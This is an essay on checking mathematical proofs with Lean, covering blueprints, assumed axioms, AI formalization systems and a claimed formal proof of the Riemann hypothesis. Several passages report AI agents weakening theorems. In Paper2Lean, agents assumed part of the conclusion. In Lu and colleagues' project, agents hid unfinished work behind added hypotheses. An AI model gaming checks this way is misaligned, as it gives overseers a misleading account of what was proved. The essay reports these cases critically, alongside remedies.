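Even the finished project left some things for human readers to judge. Scholze's goal was a larger theorem, that spaces he calls p-liquid form a well-behaved category. He derived it from the formalized theorem by a reduction he described as "not completely obvious, but very safe". Readers also had to trust the definitions, and the main theorem depends on several thousand of them, mostly from Mathlib. Commelin and Topaz explain that the team tested the important definitions with short examples. One example proves that Ext¹(ℤ/n, ℤ/n) is isomorphic to ℤ/n. This proof would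 fail if somebody had defined every Ext group to be zero, which would have made the main theorem trivial.

### The blueprint method

The Liquid Tensor Experiment built its blueprint with leanblueprint, a tool by the mathematician Patrick Massot. The authors write the plan in LaTeX, the standard typesetting language for mathematics. For each lemma, they link to its Lean counterpart, list the definitions and lemmas it uses, and mark whether its statement and proof exist in Lean. The software turns this into a web page and a dependency graph, with boxes for definitions and ellipses for theorems and lemmas.

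The colors in the graph show which results are still conditional. A green border means that the statement is in Lean, and a green background means that its proof is too. The background is dark green only when everything the result depends on also has a formal proof. Suppose a theorem uses two lemmas, one proved and the other left as `sorry`. The theorem's background is light green because Lean has checked that it follows from the lemmas. The unfinished lemma has only a green border. A reader can therefore see which claim still needs an argument, which `#print axioms` would not show.

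Commelin and Topaz call each `sorry` a unit of "mathematical debt". For example, the team needed to know that condensed abelian groups form an abelian category, a setting in which the usual tools of homological algebra work. They entered this claim with `sorry`, and everyone could use those tools immediately. Later they split the claim into smaller ones, such as the existence of kernels, which different people could prove. Commelin and Topaz note that informal papers also postpone proofs, but readers must then check for circular reasoning themselves, whereas Lean checks for it automatically.

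In leanblueprint, people enter the status marks and dependencies by hand, so these can be wrong or out of date. In *LeanArchitect*, Zhu, Monticone and colleagues (2026) describe a tool that reads them from the code instead. When they converted five large projects, they found missing dependencies, as well as lemmas that the proofs did not use. The automatic graph also exposed a more serious problem in a project on the prime number theorem, where an AI system had proved a statement related to one of Paul Erdős's problems. Terence Tao noticed that the proof used none of the surrounding lemmas, and the formal statement turned out not to mean what was intended.

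A blueprint can also differ from the paper it is based on. Venturim and colleagues give two examples from a formalization of bounds on sets without three-term arithmetic progressions. The paper's Lemma 7 has a faithful Lean statement, but its proof depends on a `sorry` elsewhere. Proposition 19 has a faithful blueprint entry but no reliable match in the code. Only Lemma 7 has a formal statement that others can build on, though both could look like progress on the paper.

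*Lean Atlas* (Yanahama and Sannai, 2026) presents another tool, which helps readers decide which parts of the graph to check by hand. It starts from a chosen theorem and follows the definitions that affect what the theorem means, ignoring lemmas used only in its proof. For Carleson's theorem on Fourier series, this cut the number of entries to check from 1,963 to five. For a cryptography project with many layers of definitions, the average reduction was only 27%. Yanahama and Sannai treated Mathlib as trusted and measured the reduction in entries, not the time readers saved.

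The shorter list helps readers judge what a theorem means, but in an unfinished project it isn't enough for judging whether the theorem is true, because the tool can drop lemmas whose proofs still end in `sorry`. Readers need to add those lemmas back. The tool always keeps declared axioms.

### The Freiman–Ruzsa project

A second large project shows where the work in a formalization goes. In November 2023, Timothy Gowers, Ben Green, Freddie Manners and Tao proved the polynomial Freiman–Ruzsa conjecture for lists of n bits, added without carrying. For a non-empty set A of such lists, let A + A be the set of all sums of two elements of A. The theorem is that if A + A is at most K times as large as A, then one can cover A with at most 2K¹² shifted copies of some subspace no larger than A.

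Tao organized a formalization, which Lean accepted on December 5, less than a month after the four had posted their paper. In *Project completed! Thoughts and reflections?*, Tao (2023) estimated that he had written only about 5% of the code. He spent most of his time on the blueprint and on coordinating the other contributors. Many of them did not work in additive combinatorics and proved lemmas without understanding the whole argument. Tao also pointed out that people who understood the overall proof could work on the blueprint without knowing Lean.

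The most interesting parts of the mathematics were fairly easy to formalize. The steps that seemed obvious took longest, especially basic properties of independent random variables near the end. One contributor, Rémy Degenne, wrote more than 5,000 lines, all on facts about entropy that the paper recalls in an appendix.

Much of this difficulty came from gaps in the library. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *MathlibLemma*, call the missing pieces folklore lemmas, meaning facts that mathematicians use without comment but that Mathlib may not contain. Their AI system for finding and proving such facts produced 1,506 proofs that Lean accepted and that passed a screen for missing proofs and new axioms. Their work could make the obvious steps easier to formalize, which would weaken the argument for skipping them to save effort.

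The Freiman–Ruzsa project is encouraging for people who want to formalize only the doubted step. The extra work on routine facts uncovered nothing worse than minor typos in the paper. But the authors had gone through the paper several times, so it was probably more reliable than most.

The blueprint also sometimes omitted standard hypotheses, such as measurability, or described dependencies incorrectly. These errors were easy to fix, but they matter in an unfinished formalization. A reader would supply a missing hypothesis without noticing, but Lean would assume the lemma as stated, even if it is false.

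### How AI systems divide proofs into subgoals

AI systems now use much the same method. *Astrolabe* (2026) reports that Aristotle, Axiom's system and Math Inc.'s Gauss all divide formalization work along blueprint-style graphs. People sometimes write the blueprint themselves. Mathematicians had spent about two years on a detailed blueprint and part of the code for Maryna Viazovska's theorem on packing spheres in eight dimensions. EPFL's *Prof. Viazovska's proofs of sphere packing formalized with AI* says that Gauss then helped finish the formalization in five days.

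Gauss needed a very detailed plan for the prime number theorem. In a discussion among Topaz, Litt and Poiroux (2025), Poiroux explained that people had helped by rewriting statements and proofs in the blueprint and checking the critical Lean statements by hand. Topaz said that most of the lemmas would be implicit steps in an ordinary proof.

*FormalML* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "subgoal completion" for one version of this division of labor, in which a person states the theorem and outlines the proof, and an AI system fills in the steps left as `sorry`. *MechMath* (Qiu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has an AI system write the outline as well. Gemini 3.1 Pro drafts an informal proof, reviews it three times, and revises it until the proof passes all three reviews or the model reaches a limit. The model then translates the result into Lean and tries to fix any errors.

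If errors remain after a set number of rounds, a program called the Sorrifier finds the innermost error, replaces the failing piece with `sorry` and recompiles the file. It changes only one piece at a time, because a single mistake can produce many error messages further down. Once the file compiles, the system turns each remaining `sorry` into a separate theorem and repeats the process on it. This keeps the parts of the proof that already work.

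The system solved 11 of the 12 problems from the 2025 Putnam competition, a difficult contest for undergraduates. Each solved problem took an average of 114 minutes and $18.50. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved none in 32 attempts per problem without this system around it. The remaining problem was much harder for AI systems. A rival called Numina solved it, but took 34 hours and $1,000.

The gaps in these files mark steps that the AI system failed to prove. These steps may be difficult, or they may be false. Zhu and colleagues found this when they used AI to formalize a version of Taylor's theorem for functions of several variables, which approximates a function using its derivatives and gives an exact integral for the error. GPT-5 Pro wrote a blueprint, and Aristotle tried to prove each lemma. After GPT-5 Pro revised the blueprint, Aristotle proved everything except three lemmas.

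The failures revealed a mistake in the statements. GPT-5 Pro had used `deriv`, Lean's ordinary derivative, for functions known to be differentiable only on a closed interval. The ordinary derivative may not exist at an endpoint, and Lean then returns 0. Zhu and colleagues replaced it with `derivWithin`, which considers only points in the interval, and proved the remaining lemmas by hand. They had asked GPT-5 Pro to refine the blueprint, but this did not reliably fix the underlying problems, partly because Aristotle reported little beyond which lemmas it had failed to prove.

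This seems like a reason to be cautious about leaving "routine" lemmas to human readers. Readers could easily have taken the three remaining claims for technical details, since the intended mathematics was correct. It's also a reason to attempt a formal proof of every step, even without expecting to finish, because people can use the failures to decide where to look.

### What if the expert doubts the wrong step?

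Scholze's experience is a good argument against relying on expert doubt. The mathematicians who accepted his proof of the weight-monodromy conjecture had not spotted the step that contained the fatal mistake. If they had chosen a step to formalize, they might have chosen a correct one, and verifying it in Lean could have made everyone more confident in a wrong proof. A checked lemma may also be correct but differ from the statement that the surrounding informal proof requires.

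Supporters can reply that some doubts are much better grounded than others. Scholze could explain exactly why he was worried about his theorem on liquid vector spaces. The constants depended on one another in a complicated way, and probably nobody else had checked them. Other mathematicians could assess these reasons without knowing whether the proof was correct. Supporters can also point out that once Lean has accepted one step, people can go on to the remaining step that worries them most, as long as they say clearly what they have not checked.

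I find this view convincing as advice to formalize the doubted step first, but less convincing as a reason to leave the rest unformalized. We can't judge from the Liquid Tensor Experiment how well experts choose which steps to doubt, because the theorem was correct and neither half of the project revealed a serious error. A fair test would need proofs that contained errors, with a record of which steps experts had doubted beforehand.

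The reply is also weaker for proofs written by AI. Scholze had spent much of 2019 obsessed with his theorem and knew where the argument was delicate. When a model produces a paper in a few hours, there may be nobody who knows it that well. Readers can still find suspicious steps, and failed attempts at formalization can help them, but they start without an author's account of what nearly went wrong.

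## The view that published results may be assumed

One view is that a machine should check everything a paper claims to prove, but that the formal proof may assume the published results the paper relies on. Someone who formalizes only the doubted step has to guess where an error might be. This approach avoids the guess because every paper already separates what it proves from what it cites.

Mathematicians and referees already assume published results, so a new paper in effect shows that its result follows from older ones. Formalizing that deduction in Lean has advantages over prose. A prose author can cite a whole book or appeal to "standard arguments", but Lean requires an exact statement of each borrowed result. Each time a borrowed result is applied, Lean also requires a proof that its stated conditions hold.

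Soltani Moakhar and colleagues call their version of this idea "faithful Leanification". The Lean code should prove what the paper proves, assume what it assumes and follow the same argument. They also hope that separate projects will eventually connect. If one project assumes a theorem that another has proved, people can replace the assumption with the proof after checking that the two statements match.

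### Reducing Fermat's Last Theorem to the 1980s

The best-known plan of this kind was Kevin Buzzard's for Fermat's Last Theorem. In his talk *On the ingredients for Fermat*, Buzzard explained that his funding proposal promised at least to reduce the problem to theorems known in the 1980s. He summed this up as formalizing Wiles's paper but not its references. The project actually follows a more modern route, designed largely by Richard Taylor. At the time of the talk, this route had no written reference, so readers could not look up the part of the proof that Lean would check.

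The introduction to Lean's Fermat blueprint names some of the results the project would assume. One is Mazur's theorem, which limits the points of finite order on an elliptic curve over the rational numbers. Others are Langlands' cyclic base change theorem for GL₂ and the existence of Galois representations attached to certain modular forms. The first phase was due to end in 2029 with a complete proof that Fermat's Last Theorem follows from results of this kind.

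Assuming a theorem saves the work of proving it, but stating it in Lean still requires definitions of all the objects involved. In *What goes into Formalizing Fermat?*, Buzzard (2026) says that he spent most of 2025 on a joint project to define a space of automorphic forms and show that it is finite-dimensional. He could have assumed this result, which was known in the 1960s, but he wanted some of the main objects in the proof to be in Mathlib. In 2026 he turned to writing a detailed proof that a precise list of 1980s theorems implies Fermat's Last Theorem. Anthropic has since produced a complete formal proof, which includes proofs of the older results.

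The choice of decade makes the plan easier to defend. Many people have used the theorems on Buzzard's list for over 30 years, and a false one would probably have caused problems by now. A result that appeared last month has no such record. This matters more now that an AI company can release hundreds of papers in a day, and later papers may cite them.

### The two phases of Theo

*Beyond the Library*, by Soltani Moakhar and colleagues, describes Theo, a system that automates this approach. Theo is a group of AI agents, run through Claude Code, that writes Lean code from a research paper.

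In the first phase, the agents split the paper's argument into lemmas. They may declare a lemma as an axiom if it comes from earlier published work, but they must prove everything else the way the paper does. The prompt describes a correct proof by another route as "useless". Another agent checks each axiom against the result it is supposed to express, partly by comparing the code with the original directly and partly by having a model translate the code back into English without seeing the original.

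The second phase starts once the paper's own proofs are finished. The agents try to prove the axioms using the papers it cites, then the papers those cite, and so on until the proofs depend only on Mathlib. They may not change the proofs from the first phase unless an axiom turns out to be misstated.

Soltani Moakhar and colleagues tried Theo on the main theorems of seven papers. Five came from STOC, a leading conference in theoretical computer science, and two were OpenAI manuscripts. Human experts compared the formal statements with the papers. The table lists what each proof still assumes beyond Lean's three standard axioms.

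| Result | Remaining assumptions |
|---|---|
| Refutation of the direct-sum conjecture in communication complexity | None |
| Guarantees for placing a facility at the median of people's locations | None |
| A sharp version of Talagrand's selector process conjecture | One inequality from the paper itself |
| A lower bound for reconstructing a string of probabilities from damaged copies | Two analytic estimates |
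| Six moments determine a mixture of two Gaussian distributions | Three theorems from analysis |
| Disproof of Erdős's unit-distance conjecture | Two theorems from algebraic number theory |
| Proof of the cycle double cover conjecture | Three classical theorems on graphs |

The second phase succeeded completely for the direct-sum paper, where the agents proved both outside results it cites. For the cycle double cover conjecture, they traced two cited results back to three older theorems, one published in 1912. The two assumptions left in the unit-distance proof seem a natural place to stop, because a separate formalization with another AI system, Aleph Prover, assumes the same two.

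Soltani Moakhar and colleagues regard the number of axioms as an honest measure of how self-contained each paper is. It is a poor measure for the selector process paper. The one remaining axiom there is an inequality that the paper claims to prove, but the published proof does not work as written, and Theo did not find another. If only cited results may be assumed, this axiom is a gap in the main argument. Counting axioms alone would rank this formalization above the one for unit distances, although, of the two, only the unit-distance formalization covers everything new in its paper.

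Even when the count of assumed results is zero, the formal statements can differ from the paper's. The paper on medians claims that its bound never decreases as a certain parameter grows, but supports this only with a plot, so the formal theorem omits the claim. Two of its other guarantees concern ⌊cn⌋ copies of a predicted location, where n is the number of people. They can fail when cn is not a whole number, so the formal versions assume that it is. Both changes are reasonable, but readers will find them only by comparing the formal statements with the paper's.

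### Other ways to draw the boundary

Theo took the idea of using axioms for earlier work from a system called MerLean (Ren, Li and Qi, 2026), which makes up to 30 attempts at each statement. If these fail, an "axiom phase" turns whatever is blocking the proof into axioms. This happened for 9.1% of the 44 statements in a paper on quantum codes, mostly because Mathlib lacked standard tools such as the Künneth formula, which describes the homology of a product. Ren and colleagues say that axioms should be neither so elementary that each paper requires rebuilding a whole field nor so advanced that the main result becomes trivial.

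An AI system's failure to prove a claim seems a worse reason to assume it than publication, because the system may have failed because the claim is false. Ren and colleagues found a related problem in an unpublished manuscript, where one lemma kept needing an axiom. They found that a definition left out a constraint the author had taken for granted. Once the manuscript included that constraint, MerLean completed the formalization. If they had kept the axiom, they would have missed the mistake.

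Other systems do not allow extra axioms. *AIProver* (Jana, Hoang and colleagues, 2026) counts a proof as complete only if it uses no axioms beyond Lean's standard ones. *Paper2Lean* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2026) has the same rule but makes it easier to follow by first building a library of background results. This library, Foundation, has 48,005 lines on convex analysis and optimization, based partly on a textbook. AI agents then formalized 20 optimization papers on top of Foundation and Mathlib. All 20 projects compiled without `sorry`, and experts judged 473 of the 494 items (95.7%) to be faithful to their sources.

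Banning axioms did not stop the agents from making assumptions. After repeated failures, Paper2Lean can add a hypothesis to the theorem it is trying to prove. Sometimes this is right, as with a 2003 theorem about an iterative algorithm. The agents added the condition that the distance between successive steps tends to zero, which the paper's proof uses "by hypothesis" although the theorem does not state it.

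In another case, the agents assumed part of what they had to prove. A 2023 paper proves that the speed v(t) of a system slowed by friction never increases and that t·v(t) tends to 0. In their version, the agents assumed that v(t) tends to 0, along with several other facts that the paper derives on the way. Lean accepted the proof without extra axioms, but the theorem was weaker than the original. The human reviewers rewrote the statement without these hypotheses.

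*EconCSLib* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library for economics and computation whose code is AI-generated. When Mathlib lacks a standard result, Garg writes, one can wait for somebody to add it, build it oneself, find a proof that avoids it, or "declare 'victory'" by assuming it. He assumed standard results from complexity theory for two papers, and lists both as only partially formalized. This label seems right, since it takes the author little effort and lets readers know to look for the assumptions.

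### How a missing word can prove everything

A small mistake in an axiom can make a whole formalization worthless. Suppose a paper cites the extreme value theorem, that a continuous real-valued function on a compact space attains a maximum. A closed interval such as [0, 1] is a typical compact space. The theorem needs the space to be nonempty, but a textbook can leave this out because no reader would apply the theorem to a space with no points. Suppose the author of the Lean code leaves it out too:

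```lean
import Mathlib

axiom exists_max (X : Type) [TopologicalSpace X] [CompactSpace X]
    (f : X → ℝ) (hf : Continuous f) : ∃ x, ∀ y, f y ≤ f x

theorem oops : False :=
  let ⟨x, _⟩ := exists_max Empty (fun _ => 0) continuous_const
  x.elim
```

Under the axiom, for every compact space X and every continuous function f on X, there is a point x where f is at least as large as anywhere else. The theorem `oops` applies this to the empty space. A space is compact if, whenever open sets cover it, finitely many of them already do. The empty space is compact because no sets are needed to cover it. The function that sends every point to 0 is continuous, so the axiom implies that the empty space contains a point where this function is largest. But the empty space has no points, so `oops` is a proof of `False`, from which every other statement follows.

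Nobody would write `oops` on purpose in a research project, but the same thing could happen by accident if a long proof applied the axiom to an intersection of sets that turned out to be empty. An AI system searching for any proof that compiles might also find this one. Lean's list of axioms would include `exists_max`, but a reader who looked it up would see a statement very close to a familiar theorem.

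The final theorem may still be true if an axiom is false, and its proof may not depend on the mistake. If every space in the argument is nonempty, the author can easily repair the proof by adding the missing condition. But until the proof is repaired, Lean's acceptance of the theorem is not evidence that it is true.

### When the citation itself is wrong

The missing word is one example of a misremembered theorem. A related error in ordinary papers is to cite a theorem correctly but use it where its conditions do not hold. Lean is good at catching this, as long as the assumed theorem is stated with its conditions. "Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE" (Lu, Deng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a misused conclusion. It formalizes part of the proof of MIP* = RE, a theorem about what a verifier can learn by questioning two provers who share quantum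 entanglement. One step in the published argument left an error bound unchanged, although the proposition it relied on adds an extra term. The same mistake was not possible in Lean, because the formal proposition includes the term.

The source may also be wrong, and then copying it accurately does not help. Lu and colleagues report that a gap in the proof of a result about a test for low-degree polynomials affected several later papers, including the original proof of MIP* = RE. If somebody had formalized that original proof and assumed the earlier result, Lean could have accepted every new step without exposing the gap.

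A project from October 2026 gives some idea of how often such problems occur. *The LeBrun–Salamon conjecture is true in dimensions up to 56* (Daura Serrano, Gohr and colleagues, 2026) proves that, in those dimensions, the curved spaces called positive quaternionic Kähler manifolds all belong to a known list of highly symmetric examples, the Wolf spaces. Earlier work had settled the conjecture up to dimension 16. Large language models helped extensively with the research, and AI agents wrote about 240,000 lines of Lean. The formal theorem covers the main part of the result, that these spaces are symmetric.

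At first the formalization assumed 48 results from the literature. Daura Serrano and colleagues gave an AI agent several hours to test these assumptions, either by finding a counterexample to one of them or by using them to prove the conjecture in a higher dimension than the team thought possible. The agent did not prove the conjecture in a higher dimension, but it found that two of the 48 assumptions were wrong. The code for one matched the published statement, which was false, and the code for the other did not match its source.

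Two errors out of 48 is about 4%, but this is only one project, and its authors were looking for errors and fixed both quickly. A theorem may depend on every assumption in its list, so even a small error rate adds up. If each assumption independently had a 2% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be about 62% with 48 assumptions and 29% with 17.

### Comparing the remedies

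Many authors now make their assumptions hypotheses of the final theorem instead of declaring axioms. If `exists_max` were a hypothesis of one theorem, that theorem would be useless because nobody could prove the hypothesis, but no other theorem in the file could use it. The assumption would also appear in the theorem's statement. *The Fundamental Theorem of Asset Pricing, Formalized in Lean 4* (2026) puts an assumed result in the statement for this reason, since an audit of the axioms would otherwise miss it. *A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (2026) does the same with what it calls "bridge hypotheses".

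This works well for a short list attached to the main theorem, but less well deep inside a large project. Lu and colleagues found that when an agent could not construct an object needed for a lemma, it might assume that the object existed, and any theorem that used the lemma then had to supply it. In late April 2026 their project had a single explicit `sorry`, but 114 of its 283 target entries were still not fully formalized. When the agents restored the intended statements, the number of `sorry`s rose to ten, which gave a better picture of the remaining work. The team later added automatic checks for suspicious hypotheses, such as those that repeat a theorem's conclusion, and finished the proof in May.

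*Hypothesis-Disciplined Multi-Agent Automated Formalization of Asymptotic Statistical Theory* (2026) ties the extra structure in its formal statements to a quotation from the source, a prerequisite that the source implies, or a technical requirement of Lean. Such a rule should catch cases like Paper2Lean's friction theorem, because no quotation would support the extra hypotheses. It cannot detect errors in the source, and it can be too strict, since the exact form a proof needs may not appear in print. Daura Serrano and colleagues accepted some assumptions that a specialist could derive from a cited paper in a few lines of prose. Checking one of these requires following the derivation as well as looking up the reference.

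Authors can also test assumptions, most simply by trying extreme cases such as the empty space, dimension zero or a constant function. This would have exposed `exists_max` immediately. An AI agent can do much more of this testing than a person would have patience for. But a failed search for a contradiction is fairly weak evidence. Daura Serrano and colleagues note that it would have been hard to derive a contradiction in Lean from either of the two errors their agent found.

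The most reliable remedy is to prove the assumption and remove it. Daura Serrano and colleagues did this until 16 assumptions remained for quaternionic dimensions up to 12 and 17 for dimensions 13 and 14. Once an assumption is proved, a mismatch between its formal statement and the literature no longer threatens the main theorem. But people tend to remove the easiest assumptions first. Those that remain probably need theory that Mathlib lacks, and may also be the hardest to state correctly.

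Even if every assumption were removed, the definitions would still need checking. The LeBrun–Salamon project added about 500 definitions to Mathlib. Its authors estimate, from a sample that an AI model reviewed, that 40 to 50 of them would take significant work to check. If a mistake in one of them meant that no space satisfied the formal definition of a positive quaternionic Kähler manifold, the main theorem would be vacuously true. The authors consider this unlikely, partly because the formal argument follows the written one closely. But they have not constructed an example of such a space in Lean, and they regard doing so as more important than removing more of the 17 assumptions.

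## The view that only a complete proof of a checked statement counts

If even one result is assumed or one step is left in prose, somebody has to judge that part, and for a research paper this usually takes a specialist. People who accept only complete formal proofs conclude that partial checking barely helps readers, who still need to understand the subject and must now also work out how the code fits the paper. With a complete formal proof, readers can ignore the argument and examine a single statement and the definitions it uses.

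Langley (2026) applies this view to software in *We have proof automation now*: "once the statement is correct, the contents of its proof are irrelevant". He adds two qualifications, neither of which affects whether the theorem is true. Programmers may have to repair a proof whenever the program changes, and a complicated proof can use up a computer's memory.

Kevin Buzzard came to Lean because he no longer trusted many mathematicians on technical details. In *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, a 2026 blog post, he recalls realizing this during a "mid-life crisis" nine years earlier. When he heard about a new counterexample, his first question was whether anyone had formalized it. He does not always require a complete formalization, though, since his own plan for Fermat's Last Theorem was to assume results from the 1980s.

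Taken literally, the view that only a complete proof counts is too strong. Checking the first half of the Liquid Tensor Experiment in Lean removed Scholze's main doubt about his theorem a year before the project finished. But he already understood the rest of the proof. For an AI-written paper that nobody has read, a checked lemma saves much less work, because a specialist still has to study the rest of the paper.

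### Buzzard's four questions

On November 12, 2026, Buzzard set out four questions to ask about any Lean repository, especially an AI-generated one. Artificial Wasteland quotes them in full:

1. "Does the Lean statement match the informal statement?" A person reads the formal theorem and its definitions and compares them with the claim in the paper.
2. "Does the code compile?" Somebody builds the whole project, in a sandbox if an AI system wrote it.
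3. "Does the code prove the theorem as stated?" The proof has to establish exactly the statement from the first question, without extra axioms or altered definitions.
4. "Does the code exploit a bug in Lean's official kernel?" Other kernels recheck the proof.

Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Buzzard recommends comparator for the third question and its `--paranoid` mode for the fourth. The first question comes first because, if the statement is wrong, the other three answers concern some other theorem.

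It is also the only one of the four that requires mathematical judgment. Buzzard writes on Xena that a mathematician who knows Lean can usually answer it easily, but some statements depend on thousands of lines of new definitions. In those cases the reader may still have a lot of work to do.

Artificial Wasteland, a website written by AI models, applied the questions to 26 of its own Lean files a week after Buzzard's post. Six kernels accepted all 26. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, and eight theorems in other files used a standard axiom that the site had said they avoided. The first question exposed more problems that further kernel checks would not have found. AI agents compared the site's prose with the code, found 13 statements that claimed more than the files proved, and listed another 20 for later review. In most of those 20, the file proved an exact result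 about its own definition, but the page discussed what the definition was supposed to represent.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function. For complex numbers s with real part greater than 1, this function is the sum

ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …

and it extends in a natural way to every other complex number except 1. It equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, which mathematicians call the trivial zeros. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed that every other zero has real part 1/2. This gives the best possible control over how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

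On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. He posted a four-page note and a Lean archive, but no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) describes an archive of 175,187 files with about 17 million lines, 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. Its five main theorems are the Riemann hypothesis and four statements of the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are used to study the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15, 19.

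No referee could have read this. Buzzard had published his questions eight days earlier, and the Lean community worked through them in about a day.

The statement was the easy part, because Mathlib already had one. In essence, it is:

```lean
def RiemannHypothesis : Prop :=
  ∀ (s : ℂ) (_ : riemannZeta s = 0)
    (_ : ¬∃ n : ℕ, s = -2 * (n + 1)) (_ : s ≠ 1), s.re = 1 / 2
```

In words, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not a trivial zero and s is not 1, then the real part of s is 1/2. The statement excludes s = 1 because the zeta function is undefined there but Lean still assigns it a value, as it does for division by zero.

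A reader then has to trust only that `riemannZeta` really is the zeta function. One reason to trust this is that the definition is older than the proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described this part of Mathlib, including the formal statement of the hypothesis, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, which a journal accepted in June 2025. They could not have adjusted the definition to suit a proof that appeared 17 months later. They also used the same theory to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult if the definitions were badly wrong.

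Mathlib also contains proofs that `riemannZeta` equals the sum above when the real part of s is greater than 1, and that it is differentiable everywhere except at 1. Only one function has both properties, so a reader who knows some complex analysis can confirm that Mathlib has the right function without studying its construction. If Alpöge had defined the zeta function himself, somewhere in 17 million lines, people would have had to find his definition and check it from scratch.

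Compiling the archive required a powerful computer but no knowledge of number theory. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, records that his build at MIT finished without errors at 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. He also compared 8,322 compiled Mathlib files with the official versions and found them byte-for-byte identical. Without this check, someone could have changed the meaning of `riemannZeta` unnoticed in a modified copy of the library. By the next day, dozens of people had compiled the archive and obtained the same exported proof.

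For the third question, the community wrote a separate file that contained the statement and imported only Mathlib. Comparator and con-leche's comparison mode, an independent tool, both confirmed that Alpöge's theorem was exactly this statement. Sutherland found that the five main theorems used only Lean's three standard axioms.

Several kernels then checked the exported proof, and one of them, Nanoda, took less than 28 minutes. The export is inert data, so any malicious code in Alpöge's files could not have interfered with these checks. On November 21, the Lean and Mathlib communities announced that the proof met all four of Buzzard's criteria and that they had "full confidence" in it.

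Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, repeated the work from the published archive, running his own checks on servers at the University of Waterloo. Lean's kernel accepted all 175,187 modules, and nanoda accepted the 1,484,729 declarations on which the five theorems depend. Rubinstein published his scripts and a dated log, including the problems he ran into, so that anyone can repeat the checks.

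The size of the proof did cause delays. Maier reports that on the morning of November 22, the official comparator run had matched the statements but had not finished its kernel checks. Buzzard had said he was waiting for that run.

A shorter proof soon made such a run practical. On November 25, Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, posted a rewritten version of about 76,000 lines and a more readable edition of 300,000. The shorter version's five theorems have the same statements as Alpöge's. On Rubinstein's machines, comparator took five hours to confirm the statements and run the shorter version through six kernels, all of which accepted it. His cluster did not allow comparator's sandbox, but Sutherland got the same result with the sandbox on. Since the statements are identical, this run would establish the theorems without the longer proof.

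A prose proof had a very different reception. Torres recounts that on the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted Alessandro Masullo's 940-page draft proof of the generalized hypothesis, written without AI. Brian Conrad, another mathematician, had already spent months on the draft. Readers using AI models found problems in about eight hours, and Vakil acknowledged them in an update to the post. Someone then has to decide whether each problem is real and whether Masullo can repair it, which is the kind of work a complete formal proof avoids.

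### Why people still want a prose proof

Alpöge also had a prose version, drafted with Claude, which ran to more than 250,000 pages, but he chose not to publish it. The formal proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not depend on the prose, so readers can be certain of the result without it, and an error in the prose would not change that.

A fully checked proof may still be poorly understood. Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ranked three AI-assisted results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them. A result on the Euler equations for fluids ranked first, with both a readable paper and a Lean proof. A result on the Navier–Stokes equations ranked second, with a clear strategy but a paper that still needed work. The Riemann proof, which existed only in Lean, ranked last. Maier writes that nobody,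 including Alpöge, could explain it from beginning to end.

The five theorems cover the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, but number theorists study many other L-functions and want to know whether the same method works for them. Knowing that Lean accepts the existing proof doesn't help them find out. Someone has to work out which ideas make the proof work and which features of the zeta function those ideas require.

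People began this work immediately. The RH atlas, *How the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis is put together* (2026), divides the argument into 14 components and links them to the Lean code. The hard part is an upper bound on a weighted sum over the primes that holds throughout certain long intervals, from Y to Y^(3/2), with Y as large as one likes. The proof obtains this bound from long chains of theta lifts, which carry highly symmetric functions from one group to another. An analytic argument then shows that a zero of the zeta function with real part greater than 1/2 would contradict the bound. The zeta function's symmetry pairs each nontrivial zero with real part less than 1/2 with one whose real part is greater than 1/2, so every nontrivial zero has real part 1/2.

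Rubinstein has written a longer guide with the help of three AI systems. The November 22 version has 265 pages and derives the Riemann hypothesis from an inequality of this kind, along with two further estimates. It reduces the main inequality to 13 hypotheses, none of which it proves outright. The guide would be badly incomplete as a standalone proof, but it can still be useful as an explanation of a theorem that Lean has already checked, because its gaps do not put the result in doubt. They show which parts people still have to explain in ordinary mathematical language.

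Many people want such explanations. According to Plus Maths' *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, hundreds of mathematicians crowded into a Cambridge lecture theatre on December 1 to hear Thorne talk about the proof.

### Is a Lean check an appeal to authority?

A week before the Riemann proof appeared, Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician at the Université du Québec à Montréal, objected to this way of accepting theorems. In his essay Proofs and Prompts, he says he believes claims checked in Lean, but that doing so is "basically an appeal to authority". By his standard, he does not know a result is true until he has studied it and convinced himself.

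The standard comes from Descartes, who resolved to accept nothing until he was entirely convinced of it. Friedman illustrates it with an example from the mathematician David Bessis. A straight line can meet a circle in at most two points, and anyone who doubts this can be convinced by trying and failing to picture a line that meets it in three. A certificate from Lean gives the conclusion without that experience. Friedman also draws on the philosopher Catarina Dutilh Novaes, who describes deduction as a dialogue between a prover and a skeptic who resists every step. He thinks Lean mechanizes the skeptic's role but is an unsatisfying substitute for a human skeptic.

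One reply is that mathematicians have always relied on authority, since they regularly cite theorems whose proofs they have never read. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls David Hilbert's definition of a proof as a sequence of formal statements, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones. This definition let mathematicians boast that their results were absolute and did not depend on anyone's agreement. Nesterov calls that "always merely a convenient lie" because, as far as he knows, nobody has ever submitted a paper written strictly in Hilbert's system. Complete Lean proofs come much closer to the definition than ordinary papers do.

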